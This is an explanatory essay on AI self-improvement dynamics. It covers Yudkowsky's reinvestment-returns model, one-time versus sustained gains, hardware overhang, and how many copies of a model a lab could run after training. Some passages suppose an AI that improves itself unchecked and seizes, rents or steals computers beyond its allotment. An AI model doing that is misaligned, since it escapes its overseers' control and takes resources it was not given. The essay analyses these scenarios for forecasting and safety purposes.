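# One-Time Gains, Sustained Returns and Hardware Overhang in AI Self-Improvement

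## One-time and sustained gains in Yudkowsky's 2013 report

Recursive self-improvement is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's own abilities to make that system, or its successor, more capable. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Whether it would depends on quantities that Good did not supply. An AI that improves itself becomes somewhat better at finding improvements, but the next improvement may also be harder to find.

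In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) posed the returns on cognitive reinvestment as an open problem. These returns are how much further improvement an AI gets by putting its gains in thinking ability back into improving itself, whether through better algorithms, faster computers or more computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the report from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. When he announced it, he asked whether the process would "die out or blow up". To keep the question manageable, he assumed an AI that tries to improve as fast as it can, and left aside whether anyone would stop it.

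### Fermi's pile and the factor k

Yudkowsky turned to nuclear physics for a simple model of a process that can do either. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, each of which may split another atom. The effective neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines it as the number of neutrons produced in one generation divided by the number absorbed or lost.

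On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team tested this in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, with a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team held it back with cadmium-coated rods, which absorb neutrons. Then they drew one rod out in steps. After each step the neutron level rose and settled at a new plateau. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the level would not settle. With k at 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes. The team shut the pile down after 28 minutes, by which time the level had doubled fourteen times and grown about 16,000-fold.

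The plateaus follow from a short sum. Suppose that one unit of improvement leads to k further units, each of those to k more, and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), as long as k is below 1.

At k = 0.5, a single unit of improvement adds up to 2 units. At k = 0.9, it adds up to 10. At k = 1.1, the total grows without limit, reaching about 1,160 after 50 terms and about 138,000 after 100. Feedback is present in all three cases, but it dies away in the first two. Showing that an AI's improvements help it find more improvements is therefore not enough to show that the gains will be sustained. Each improvement must also lead to at least as much further improvement.

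Near the threshold, a small difference in k can determine whether the total is limited. In an earlier blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky compared a k of 0.9994 with Fermi's 1.0006, a difference of about a tenth of one percent. At 0.9994, one neutron leads to a total of about 1,700, while at 1.0006 the total has no limit.

The speed of a chain reaction depends on the time between generations as well as on k. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as they arrived. According to Yudkowsky, a pile with the same k of 1.0006 from immediate neutrons alone would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. The counterpart in AI is the time a gain takes to become available for reinvestment. A program can run an improved version of itself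 at once, whereas a plan that depends on new chip factories takes years.

A footnote in the report compares an investment that returns 100-fold once a year with one that returns 1.001-fold every hour. The hourly investment returns more over a year, about 6,300-fold, because its gains compound 8,760 times. This holds only if the small gains keep coming. They take about 192 days to pass 100-fold, and an AI that ran out of them before then would have done better with the yearly investment. Yudkowsky accepts that changes to an AI's code will eventually reach a ceiling, but he expects the AI to get a long way before that.

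Yudkowsky offers the comparison with the pile as an illustration and says he is not arguing by analogy. Neutrons repeat the same event, while an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. As he had noted in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, it must invent a new one each time, so its k could only be an average over many different discoveries. Unlike uranium, an AI would also look for ways around obstacles. I think the most important difference is one that readers of the 2008 post raised, which is that Fermi had a theory that let him predict which layer would matter, and nobody had such a theory for AI. Yudkowsky concedes this in the 2013 report.

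Because k is unknown, Yudkowsky sketches three very different forecasts. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Most search problems grow exponentially, so an AI that spends w units of thought on improving itself gets back only about log(w). Reinvesting that gain then adds almost nothing. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round returns 6.908, and the second and later rounds return 6.915. In "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. In the "intelligence explosion", the outcome he expects, k is well above 1 and each round is short.

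### Three kinds of gain

These forecasts differ in what an improvement does to later growth. Take a capability that stands at 100 and grows by 10% per period.

A one-time gain raises the level of capability but leaves its growth rate unchanged. If capability grows by 10% per period, an initial jump of 50% puts it log 1.5 / log 1.1, or about 4.3, periods ahead, and it stays that far ahead. If the growth rate rises to 15% instead, the lead widens, reaching 4.7 periods after ten periods and 9.3 after twenty. Under sustained acceleration, the growth rate itself keeps rising because each gain helps to produce the next. In the table, it starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point each period.

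| | After 10 periods | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (10% growth) | 259 | 673 | 1,740 |
| One-time gain of 50% | 389 | 1,010 | 2,620 |
| Higher growth rate (15%) | 405 | 1,640 | 6,620 |
| Sustained acceleration | 386 | 3,450 | 66,600 |

After ten periods, the three improved paths are within 5% of one another, so someone who measured only the level at that point could not tell which path the capability was on. After thirty periods, sustained acceleration has produced about 25 times as much as the one-time gain.

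If k stays constant above 1 and every round takes the same time, growth is exponential, with a steady percentage rate that can be low. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that productivity in developed countries grew by 0.75% a year for much of the twentieth century, a rate at which doubling takes about 93 years. For sustained acceleration, either k must rise or the rounds must get shorter.

Yudkowsky illustrates shorter rounds with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, which he takes to happen every 18 months with human researchers. If the researchers are themselves programs running on the newest computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes 9 because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes 4.5, and so on, and all the intervals sum to 36 months. In continuous form, if y is the researchers' experienced time and computer speed grows as eʸ, then dy/dt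 = eʸ, and the solution goes to infinity at a finite date. He does not believe the figure of 36 months, since physical limits would intervene and experiments take time. He keeps the weaker claim that research should speed up substantially when researchers can reinvest in their own speed.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is the closest thing to a historical test. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and humans can do far more, including travel to the Moon. If fairly modest changes to a brain led to such a large difference, an AI that redesigned itself might see returns on a similar scale. In the section "One-Time Gains", Yudkowsky presents the best case he can find against this inference, then disputes it.

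The case for one-time gains begins with causes of human success other than better brains. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can tell each other what they know. Nobody discovers electricity and builds a power station alone. Whatever part of human success comes from numbers and shared knowledge cannot also count as a return on better brains. Similarly, an investor who knows that a portfolio gained 20% must lower their estimate of the bonds' return on learning that the shares did well. Language let knowledge build up across people and centuries, and a species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once. Abstraction may be a similar threshold, since humans can grasp the number thirty-seven and some can learn linear algebra, while chimpanzees can do neither. If these one-time changes explain most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, little of it remains to credit to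 larger brains and better algorithms, and we should not expect an AI that improved on the human brain to gain as much over humans as humans gained over chimpanzees.

One objection is that the benefits of sharing knowledge cannot be neatly separated from those of intelligence, because shared knowledge helps only minds able to use it. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not arrive at linear algebra in a million years.

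Yudkowsky then raises the possibility that humans may be 1% of the way over the communication threshold rather than 99%. People pass on knowledge through speech and writing, slowly and with losses. AIs might copy whole skills, or make thousands of copies of their best thinker.

The defender of one-time gains can answer this with simple arithmetic. Imagine 100 million people who cannot share any thought, so any project can draw on only one person's work. If they manage to pool 1% of their thinking, a project can draw on the equivalent of a million people, which is more than a thousand minds with perfect communication could provide. The first 1% thus multiplies the available thought by a million, while going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only 99. But in the example of 10% growth per period, that factor of 99 would still be worth a lead of about 48 periods. Even on assumptions that favour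 the sceptic, a large gain could be left for AI, although it would be a one-time gain.

Yudkowsky replies with the historical example of the printing press. If speech and writing had already captured most of the benefit of sharing knowledge, printing should have added little, yet the returns that followed it seem to have been greater than those of speech or writing. The example is suggestive at best, because some three centuries separate the press from the Industrial Revolution, much else changed in between, and the report does not measure how much of the later growth printing caused.

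Yudkowsky spends less time on the argument from abstraction. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think anything thinkable, so no superintelligence exists. This idea draws on the computer science result that a simple machine with enough memory and time can imitate any other computer. A patient person with endless paper tape could, in principle, simulate a mathematician's brain by hand. Yudkowsky answers that this person would still not understand linear algebra, and that an immortal mouse could pass the same test. Being able to imitate any computation is a very low bar, and is little evidence of how well a mind thinks. He also sees a further threshold ahead, the ability to rewrite one's own code to form new concepts for each new problem.

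There is some evidence that larger brains kept bringing benefits. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%, the result can be a smaller brain or one that does more thinking. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, brains should have shrunk as their wiring improved. They grew about fourfold over the course of human evolution, so Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable. That looks more like a series of gains than the lucky crossing of a single threshold. He also acknowledges the limits of this evidence. Natural selection acts on reproductive success, which is only an indirect measure of thinking, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, so the growth seems to have stopped. The leap from stone tools to spacecraft came after that, with brains that had hardly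 changed, as one would expect if it came from accumulated knowledge.

A decade later, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gave the one-time argument a more definite mechanism. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Pope points out that in most species nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. A human brain makes perhaps 1.2 billion learning updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Humans leapt ahead because culture removed a huge waste that was peculiar to evolution. AI developers put most of their computing power into a few large models instead of training and deleting millions of small ones, so they have no waste of that size to remove.

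Culture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since other animals also teach their young or, like beavers with their dams, leave things behind for them. If culture offered such a large and accessible opportunity, there must be a reason only one species exploited it so thoroughly, and better brains are an obvious candidate. Pope's argument weakens the human leap as a precedent for AI, but it doesn't determine k. Pope allows that AIs doing AI research could create a feedback loop and a fast rise in capabilities, though he expects the rise to be less abrupt than the one culture produced.

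### Are all gains one-time?

Yudkowsky replies more generally to this line of argument that every gain from optimization is in a sense one-time, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. This is true, so the fact that humans could acquire language only once doesn't show that such gains have run out, though it doesn't show that they will continue either. Unrepeatable inventions sustain growth only if new ones keep arriving that are large enough, for the effort they take, to make up for the ones already used. The dispute is about whether that will happen.

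The remark also blurs two meanings of "one-time", an event that happens once and a gain that raises capability once. Language arrived once, but human knowledge went on compounding afterwards, while chimpanzee tools barely changed. In the terms of the table, a single event brought a lasting change in the growth rate. Hanson, whom Yudkowsky quotes at length, similarly sees farming and industry as rare transitions to faster modes of growth. So even if a critic is right that the human thresholds will never recur, an AI that crossed one new threshold of its own might still grow faster from then on.

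One-time gains can also trigger further one-time gains. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that among early humans the ability to model others led to self-modelling, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded cleverness still more. Farming led to trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing. Each step happens only once, but growth continues as long as each step makes the next one easier. He admitted that the order of events is hard to recover from fossils, and humans are only a single example.

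Yudkowsky concedes that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain. As the table shows, quite different processes can produce nearly the same level for ten periods. The choice of measure also makes the records harder to interpret. In a later debate, recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual by the measures they cared about. In 2013 he proposed modeling the causes of growth, with a separate curve for each kind of investment, and discarding the combinations that are inconsistent with history.

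Without such a model, his position rests on a judgment of plausibility. He readily believes that humans have crossed real thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way over them, when 10% or 0.03% would be as plausible, and he is extremely sceptical that no more lie ahead. The percentages are guesses, but humans do lack some specific abilities. They cannot edit the code of their own minds, carry out a billion steps of reasoning without error, or add a second brain when the first proves too small. An AI, by contrast, could expand onto any computers it was able to rent or seize, and it would gain most from this if a hardware overhang had left many powerful machines within its reach.

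## Taking over computers that already exist

A hardware overhang occurs when someone develops the software for powerful AI after there is already enough computing hardware to run many such systems. AI Impacts, a group that works on AI forecasting, gives this definition in its reference page *Hardware overhang*. If people can divert that hardware to AI, many more powerful systems will probably follow soon after the first. If hardware is instead still expensive when the software arrives, the first powerful AI is very expensive and such systems stay rare.

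The longer the software is delayed, the more AIs a laboratory can run when it arrives. Suppose the price of computing power halves every 18 months and a laboratory can afford to run only one human-level AI today. If the software takes another ten years, the laboratory could run about 100 on the same budget. If it takes twenty years, the laboratory could run about 10,000.

### Early and late AI

In a 2008 debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what more computing power would achieve once computers could run minds. As Yudkowsky recounts it, Hanson pictured an economy of software copies of scanned human brains, in which anyone who bought more computers could turn them into skilled workers almost at once. Yudkowsky thought extra copies were the least valuable use of that computing power, which could instead make minds faster,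 larger or, best of all, better designed. One of his reasons was that a processor split into ten poorly connected parts can never outperform the original and does much worse on many problems. Hanson replied that he had left these other factors out of his model but did not think them negligible. If Yudkowsky is right, counting possible copies understates the value of an overhang.

The timing of AI became the main issue in 2010, when Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford examined a popular forecast in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. According to the forecast, processing power greater than the human brain's will become cheap within a few decades and the software will probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The step about software is the weak one. In a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities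 are softer* (2010), Sandberg pointed out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, while machine intelligence had grown far less.

Sandberg then asked how much spare hardware there would be when the first human-level AI ran. If hardware has been the obstacle, researchers will build that AI as soon as they can afford to, on something close to the largest computer available. They will have little hardware left for more copies, and at first the AI can grow no faster than hardware does. If software has been the obstacle, hardware will have kept improving for years after it was good enough to run the AI, so researchers can immediately run many copies, or a much faster or larger version. He concluded that an early intelligence explosion would be comparatively gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently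 for one that is both late and smooth.

This argument is in some tension with itself. Sandberg expects software to develop slowly partly because research is hard to divide among researchers. For example, 10,000 people working for a year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. The same would apply to 10,000 copies of an AI, so the spare machines would speed up research by much less than the number of copies suggests. Running the AI faster would help more than running more copies, because a faster mind gets through a sequence of steps sooner. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, argued that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available when it is ready may be able to run AI at far more than human speed. Some of the delay would remain, because researchers of any speed have to wait for the results of experiments.

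Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this idea a "computing overhang" in a 2012 survey, and Nick Bostrom called it a "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) when he discussed how abruptly machines might overtake people.

### Existing machines before new factories

Yudkowsky describes the same situation in his arguments about hardware, but without that label. His forecast of a fast takeoff assumes that an AI can make large gains from the computing power it already has, or from whatever it can rent, buy or steal at short notice. He expects an AI to turn to new chip factories only if every other kind of improvement has stalled. He therefore no longer gives much weight to Moore's Law, although at seventeen he used to ask people what would happen to it once computers did the research.

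A simple count suggests that existing computers might not be enough to match humanity's combined brainpower. Seven billion people, each with 100 billion neurons, a thousand synapses per neuron and about a hundred firings per second, perform roughly 10²⁶ operations per second. Yudkowsky thinks this figure is far too high as a measure of what humanity brings to any one problem, because most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, spend years in school and duplicate one another's work. After these deductions, he suspects, a moderately well-funded project could simply buy as much effective computing power as civilisation applies to the problems that matter for AI. He does not estimate the size of the deductions, however, so his argument gives a reason to distrust 10²⁶ but does not establish a better figure.

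The AI must also be able to use the computers it acquires. Yudkowsky's fast scenario requires a design clean enough to spread over more and more hardware while still acting as one system. In the contrasting scenario, any large AI breaks up into pieces with their own goals because its parts can't communicate enough. As some evidence on this, he cited a 1999 chess game played over the internet between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and more than 50,000 people. The crowd lost but played far better than its best individual members could have, and he thought it would have done better if its members could have copied skills from one another. Yudkowsky noted in an update that this evidence is weaker than it first seemed, because Kasparov had been reading the crowd's forum during the game.

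Another objection is that the first AI might have no spare hardware to take over. It could be a slow program that already occupies a large fraction of the world's computers, and someone might build it that way to give people time to react. Yudkowsky could not rule this out, but he doubted that it would be safe. An AI that needs so much hardware probably has poor algorithms, and so has more to gain from improving them. If it finds a way to do the same thinking with a tenth of the computing power, it frees nine-tenths of its machines and creates an overhang. Starting slowly on vast hardware might therefore only give the AI more hardware to exploit later. Yudkowsky said he was uncertain about this too.

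### Could more hardware push k above 1?

Taking over existing machines appears to be a one-time gain. An AI that expands from 1% of the suitable computers to all of them multiplies its hardware by 100, but it cannot do so again.

Later growth may change as well, however, because hardware and algorithms make each other more valuable. Yudkowsky compares this to a company deciding whether to pay $1 million for an innovation that improves all its processes by 1%. The purchase would be terrible for a $10 million company but great for a $1 billion company. Similarly, an AI running on more machines gains more from a slightly better algorithm. Very weak hardware can discourage improvement altogether, because early versions of a method may perform so badly on it that nobody finds it worthwhile to refine them.

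Fermi's pile came closer to criticality as his team added more of the same bricks. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might similarly go from improvements that die out (k below 1) to improvements that sustain themselves (k above 1) with more computing power alone. He imagines an incautious group whose program can significantly improve itself. Excited by the early results, the group runs it on 100,000 times as much computing power. The stock of machines is still finite, but with k above 1, each improvement to the algorithms leads to a larger one on the same machines.

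Whether this happens depends on where k starts and how strongly it responds to hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in hardware raises k by 10%. A 100,000-fold increase, which is five tenfold increases, would multiply k by 1.61, so any design whose k started above 0.62 would pass 1. If each tenfold increase raised k by only 1%, k would have to start above 0.95. Yudkowsky didn't know either number. He wrote that he saw "very little way to get any sort of quantitative grasp" on the probability, and he left it as a possibility.

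Even if k passed 1, it might not stay above it. More hardware might raise k to 1.1 for a while, but it could then fall back below 1 as the remaining improvements became harder to find. With no more machines to take over, the AI would then settle at a higher level. The result would be a one-time gain, though much larger than the hardware alone could have given.

Yudkowsky grants that such feedback between two investments usually dies down in everyday life, but he takes some encouragement from the growth of human brains, where it seems to have continued. Going from *Australopithecus* to modern humans also did not take a hundredfold larger brain, even with millions of years of better algorithms to accommodate. He infers that an AI could make large gains with the computers people have already built. The evolutionary record is evidence that those computers could be enough, but it is much weaker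 evidence that acquiring them would start a self-sustaining process, because it does not separate the effects of brain size from those of wiring.

### Chess on old computers

Chess is one of the few fields in which people have measured hardware and software separately. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had an Elo rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. (The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results.) A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a desktop processor at 2.4 billion operations per second, though he elsewhere gives the speed as 2.8 billion. It had about a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power but was rated about 500 points higher. That gap predicts a score of about 95% against Deep Blue, if the ratings are comparable. The hardware comparison is rough because Deep Blue relied on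 480 chips made specially for chess.

Yudkowsky concluded from cases like this that, in most fields where computers are visibly improving, today's algorithms on a ten-year-old computer do better than ten-year-old algorithms on today's computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested a similar claim in chess. It simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, and both slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. The slowed-down versions could examine only a limited number of positions in a game, and the post used old benchmarks to work out which historical computers could have examined that many.

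Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at full speed. When slowed to 68 million instructions per second, it fell to Kasparov's level of 2,850. A 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run 70 million, so with the right program an ordinary PC could have matched the world champion three years before a supercomputer did. The author estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a follow-up by the same author, put Stockfish's rating on a typical 1997 desktop computer at about 3,000, which would give it an expected score of about 70% against Kasparov.

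These are estimates, since the author did not run the program on a real 486. The simulations also kept memory constant, which favors very old machines, and the dates could be off by up to two years. But the author estimates that the error in computing power is below 50%, which is small compared with a factor of 100.

The same data show how little hardware alone adds to playing strength. Stockfish lost about 550 points when its computing power was cut by a factor of nearly 1,500, from full speed to that of the 486, or roughly 52 points for each halving. The gain from more hardware is logarithmic, so at that rate someone who found 100 times as many machines for it could expect a one-time gain of about 350 points.

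The chess record makes it plausible that the first successful program for a task, including general AI, wastes most of its hardware, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. But chess programmers found the better methods over two decades, so no program suddenly gained the benefit of a ten-year overhang. More importantly, playing chess better doesn't make a program better at writing chess programs. Because the gains never fed back into the process that produced them, the chess record provides no evidence about k, although it does help in estimating the size of an overhang.

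The size of the overhang also depends on the kind of hardware that already exists. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that the gap narrowed on the still older 386 machines, because a very slow computer limits what any algorithm can do. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on old hardware, and some old machines could not have run that type of network at all. If general AI requires specialised processors with a lot of memory, most ordinary computers will not count towards the overhang, but the machines used for training will. Training a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing power than running it, so a laboratory that has just finished training a powerful AI may already have the hardware to run a great many copies.

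## Computing power after a large training run or a pause

Two rules of thumb for language models give a rough idea of how many copies of a model a laboratory could run on the processors that trained it. Let N be the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and let D be the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, because the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. The compute that trained the model could therefore generate

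6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out, so only the amount of training data matters. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the same amount of compute could generate about 45 trillion tokens. A copy that produces 10 tokens a second produces about 316 million a year, so that compute could run about 143,000 copies for a year. If training took 100 days, the same machines could run about 520,000 copies at once.

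Bigger training runs usually use more data, so they leave enough compute to run more copies of the trained model. *Counting AGIs* (2024), a survey of such estimates on LessWrong, reports researcher Tom Davidson's estimate of 300,000 simultaneous copies of GPT-4. He then supposed that its successor would have ten times the parameters and be trained on ten times the data. Training it would take 100 times the compute, but each copy would need only ten times as much to run, so the laboratory could run 3 million copies.

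### From copies to workers

Ten tokens a second is a guess at how fast a person works. *Counting AGIs* lists benchmarks from about 1.2 tokens a second, the speed of human typing, to 13.3, a generous estimate for everything a person writes, says and thinks. Using that range changes the estimate of 143,000 copies to between 107,000 and 1.2 million. The estimate also leaves out any later training by trial and error, which adds to the compute available without increasing the compute needed to run each copy. Most importantly, it assumes that the processors generate text as efficiently as they train.

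*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), by the LessWrong author devrandom, avoided that assumption by starting from the measured speed of a processor. One Nvidia H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, enough to run 50 copies at 40 tokens a second each. Meta's cluster of 24,000 H100s could therefore run 1.2 million copies. The count is high partly because the cluster was large enough to generate 45 trillion tokens in about 11 days.

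A commenter objected that the processors would run short of memory first. Copies can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own memory for its task. If a future model had 100 trillion parameters and each copy needed its own memory equal to 1% of the model, a million copies would take about 10 million processors, about 400 times as many as Meta's cluster has. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies charge only three to five times as much for generating text as for reading it, which suggests a much smaller correction for memory. But those prices are averages over many short requests. The objection is stronger for research projects that last weeks, which matter most here, because each copy has far more to keep in memory.

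Earlier estimates had no such model to measure. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumed a human-level AI that takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Training it therefore takes as much computation as running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy runs at 10 tokens a second, his figures imply about 33 quadrillion tokens of training data, some 2,200 times as much as Llama 3 had, which accounts for the much larger population.

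Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated from OpenAI's hardware and message traffic that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. However, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, its output equaled the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These estimates cover only tasks that AI could already perform.

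Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, applied this method to AI research. They divided 10 trillion tokens a day, roughly what OpenAI's computers could generate, by 500,000 tokens for each researcher's day of work. This gives 20 million researchers, or 2 to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. The 500,000-token figure comes from a benchmark in which models worked on research tasks for up to eight hours, and it measures how much they wrote, not whether they did as much as a good researcher would have.

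### Models that think for longer

Since 2024, AI companies have increasingly improved their models by letting them generate more text before they answer. A laboratory that reaches human-level performance this way will be able to run fewer copies. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) calculated that if each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The 143,000 copies in the first calculation would become 1,430. Ord notes that this is equivalent to running all 143,000 copies 100 times more slowly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects that the computers used for training will be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. If those copies need 100 times as much thinking per task, they lose most or all of their speed advantage.

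Longer thinking can also reduce the compute needed for training. Suppose a laboratory uses a tenth of the training compute and makes up for it with ten times as much compute per task. It then has a tenth of the machines and each copy needs ten times as much compute, so it can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first human-level AI might cost more than the people it could replace. Ord thinks this could give policymakers and safety researchers time to study such systems before companies can afford to use them widely.

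Estimates based on the number of tokens models use for a task already include some of this overhead, so they need a smaller correction. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work, or 28 to 278 tokens for each second of that work. At those rates, the 45 trillion tokens in the first calculation would provide about 5,000 to 51,000 years of work instead of 143,000.

The cost of running AI also falls quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. Even at the slowest rate, falling prices would offset a 100-fold increase in cost in about two years. High running costs would therefore probably delay a large population of copies rather than prevent one. A two-year delay could still matter a great deal, since there would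 be few human-level systems at first.

### When the chips are all in use

Once all the training machines have been switched to running copies of the model, running more copies requires more chips or more efficient ways to run the model. The switch is therefore a one-time gain, like taking over existing computers.

The gain from moving training chips to running the new model may also be smaller than the raw numbers suggest, because AI companies already use many chips to run older models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains why the two uses should be of similar size. Over a wide range of tasks, a laboratory can use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for running the model without changing its performance. A laboratory that used 1 unit for training and 100 for running could instead use 10 for each, cutting the total from 101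 to 20. If the two uses are about equal, moving the training chips only doubles the number of copies. Ability does change abruptly, because the laboratory can replace the old model with the new one on every machine.

Copies could raise the later growth rate if they earned enough to pay for more chips. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a chip that costs $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or even $200 an hour by doing the work of a skilled employee. The profits would pay for more chips, which would run more copies. This process would be limited by how fast factories can make chips, and production of AI chips currently doubles about once a year. It would also slow down if the work left for extra copies were less valuable. 80,000 Hours expects that without robots, an additional chip would eventually earn less than it costs.

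Besides running more copies, the owner of the chips can use some of them to train a larger model, which may be worth more than a second copy of the existing one, as Shulman pointed out in a 2023 interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*. Because the copies share the same parameters, the laboratory can also train one on a new skill and send the update to all the others. Yudkowsky thought humans lacked this kind of direct transfer. Commenters on devrandom's post doubted that it would make a million copies much cleverer than one. Identical copies share the same blind spots, and training a model on one task can make it worse at another. Even if a million copies are no cleverer than one, they can do much more work. Whether that work speeds up AI progress depends on how well they can divide research among themselves and on how much harder the next improvement is to find.

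### Pausing while chips accumulate

People also use "overhang" for what might happen after governments restrict AI training. Chip factories keep working during the restriction, so when it ends, laboratories can train much larger models almost at once. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used a similar idea in 2023 to argue that building advanced AI sooner was safer. He expected an early start to lead to slower progress afterwards, "due to less of a compute overhang".

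Readers in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* disagreed about what Altman meant. One objected that if advanced AI arrived very soon, the overhang would be large because laboratories would still be training on far fewer chips than they could. Another thought Altman was comparing an early start with a ten-year delay, after which chips might be so good that a small cluster or even a laptop could run the AI. During a ten-year wait, laboratories could keep working and use each new generation of chips as it appears, or they could stop work and rush afterward. The room to scale up would go unused only if they stopped.

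Using the single word "overhang" for all these quantities invites confusion. If a laboratory trained the first human-level AI on every suitable chip in the world, it could not do a larger training run, but it could run an enormous number of copies. If it trained the AI on a small cluster, it could run only a few copies there, but it could still train a much larger model or rent machines to run more copies. The claim that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists is even less informative, because the amount needed depends on the algorithms and might be very small if they are good enough. Writers should therefore say which quantity they mean by "overhang" or name that quantity instead.

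The effect of a pause depends on how far laboratories could quickly scale up their largest training run afterwards. Suppose that the number of AI chips doubles every year and that the largest run normally grows at the same rate. After a two-year pause, there are four times as many chips. The table gives the size of the largest run as a multiple of its size when the pause began.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years, as the pause ends | After 3 years | After 4 years |
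|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Pause, then immediate catch-up | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Pause in which chips grow by only 50% a year | 1 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Pause, then at most a tripling each year | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

If laboratories catch up immediately after the pause, the largest run jumps fourfold, but only to the size it would have reached without the pause, because they cannot save unused computing time for later. To exceed that size, they would need something they could accumulate only because of the pause, such as money they would otherwise have spent on training. In practice they would probably fall short for a while, because engineers learn from each large run and would have missed two years of that experience.

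The jump could still be dangerous. A model that needs four times the original compute arrives on the same date as it would have without the pause, but people have had no chance to learn from a model that needs twice as much. Altman's argument therefore depends on when time is most useful. If researchers can make AI safe only by studying increasingly capable systems, a pause followed by a jump deprives them of the intermediate systems they need. If they can make good use of two more years with existing systems, or governments need that time to prepare, the pause may be worth the jump.

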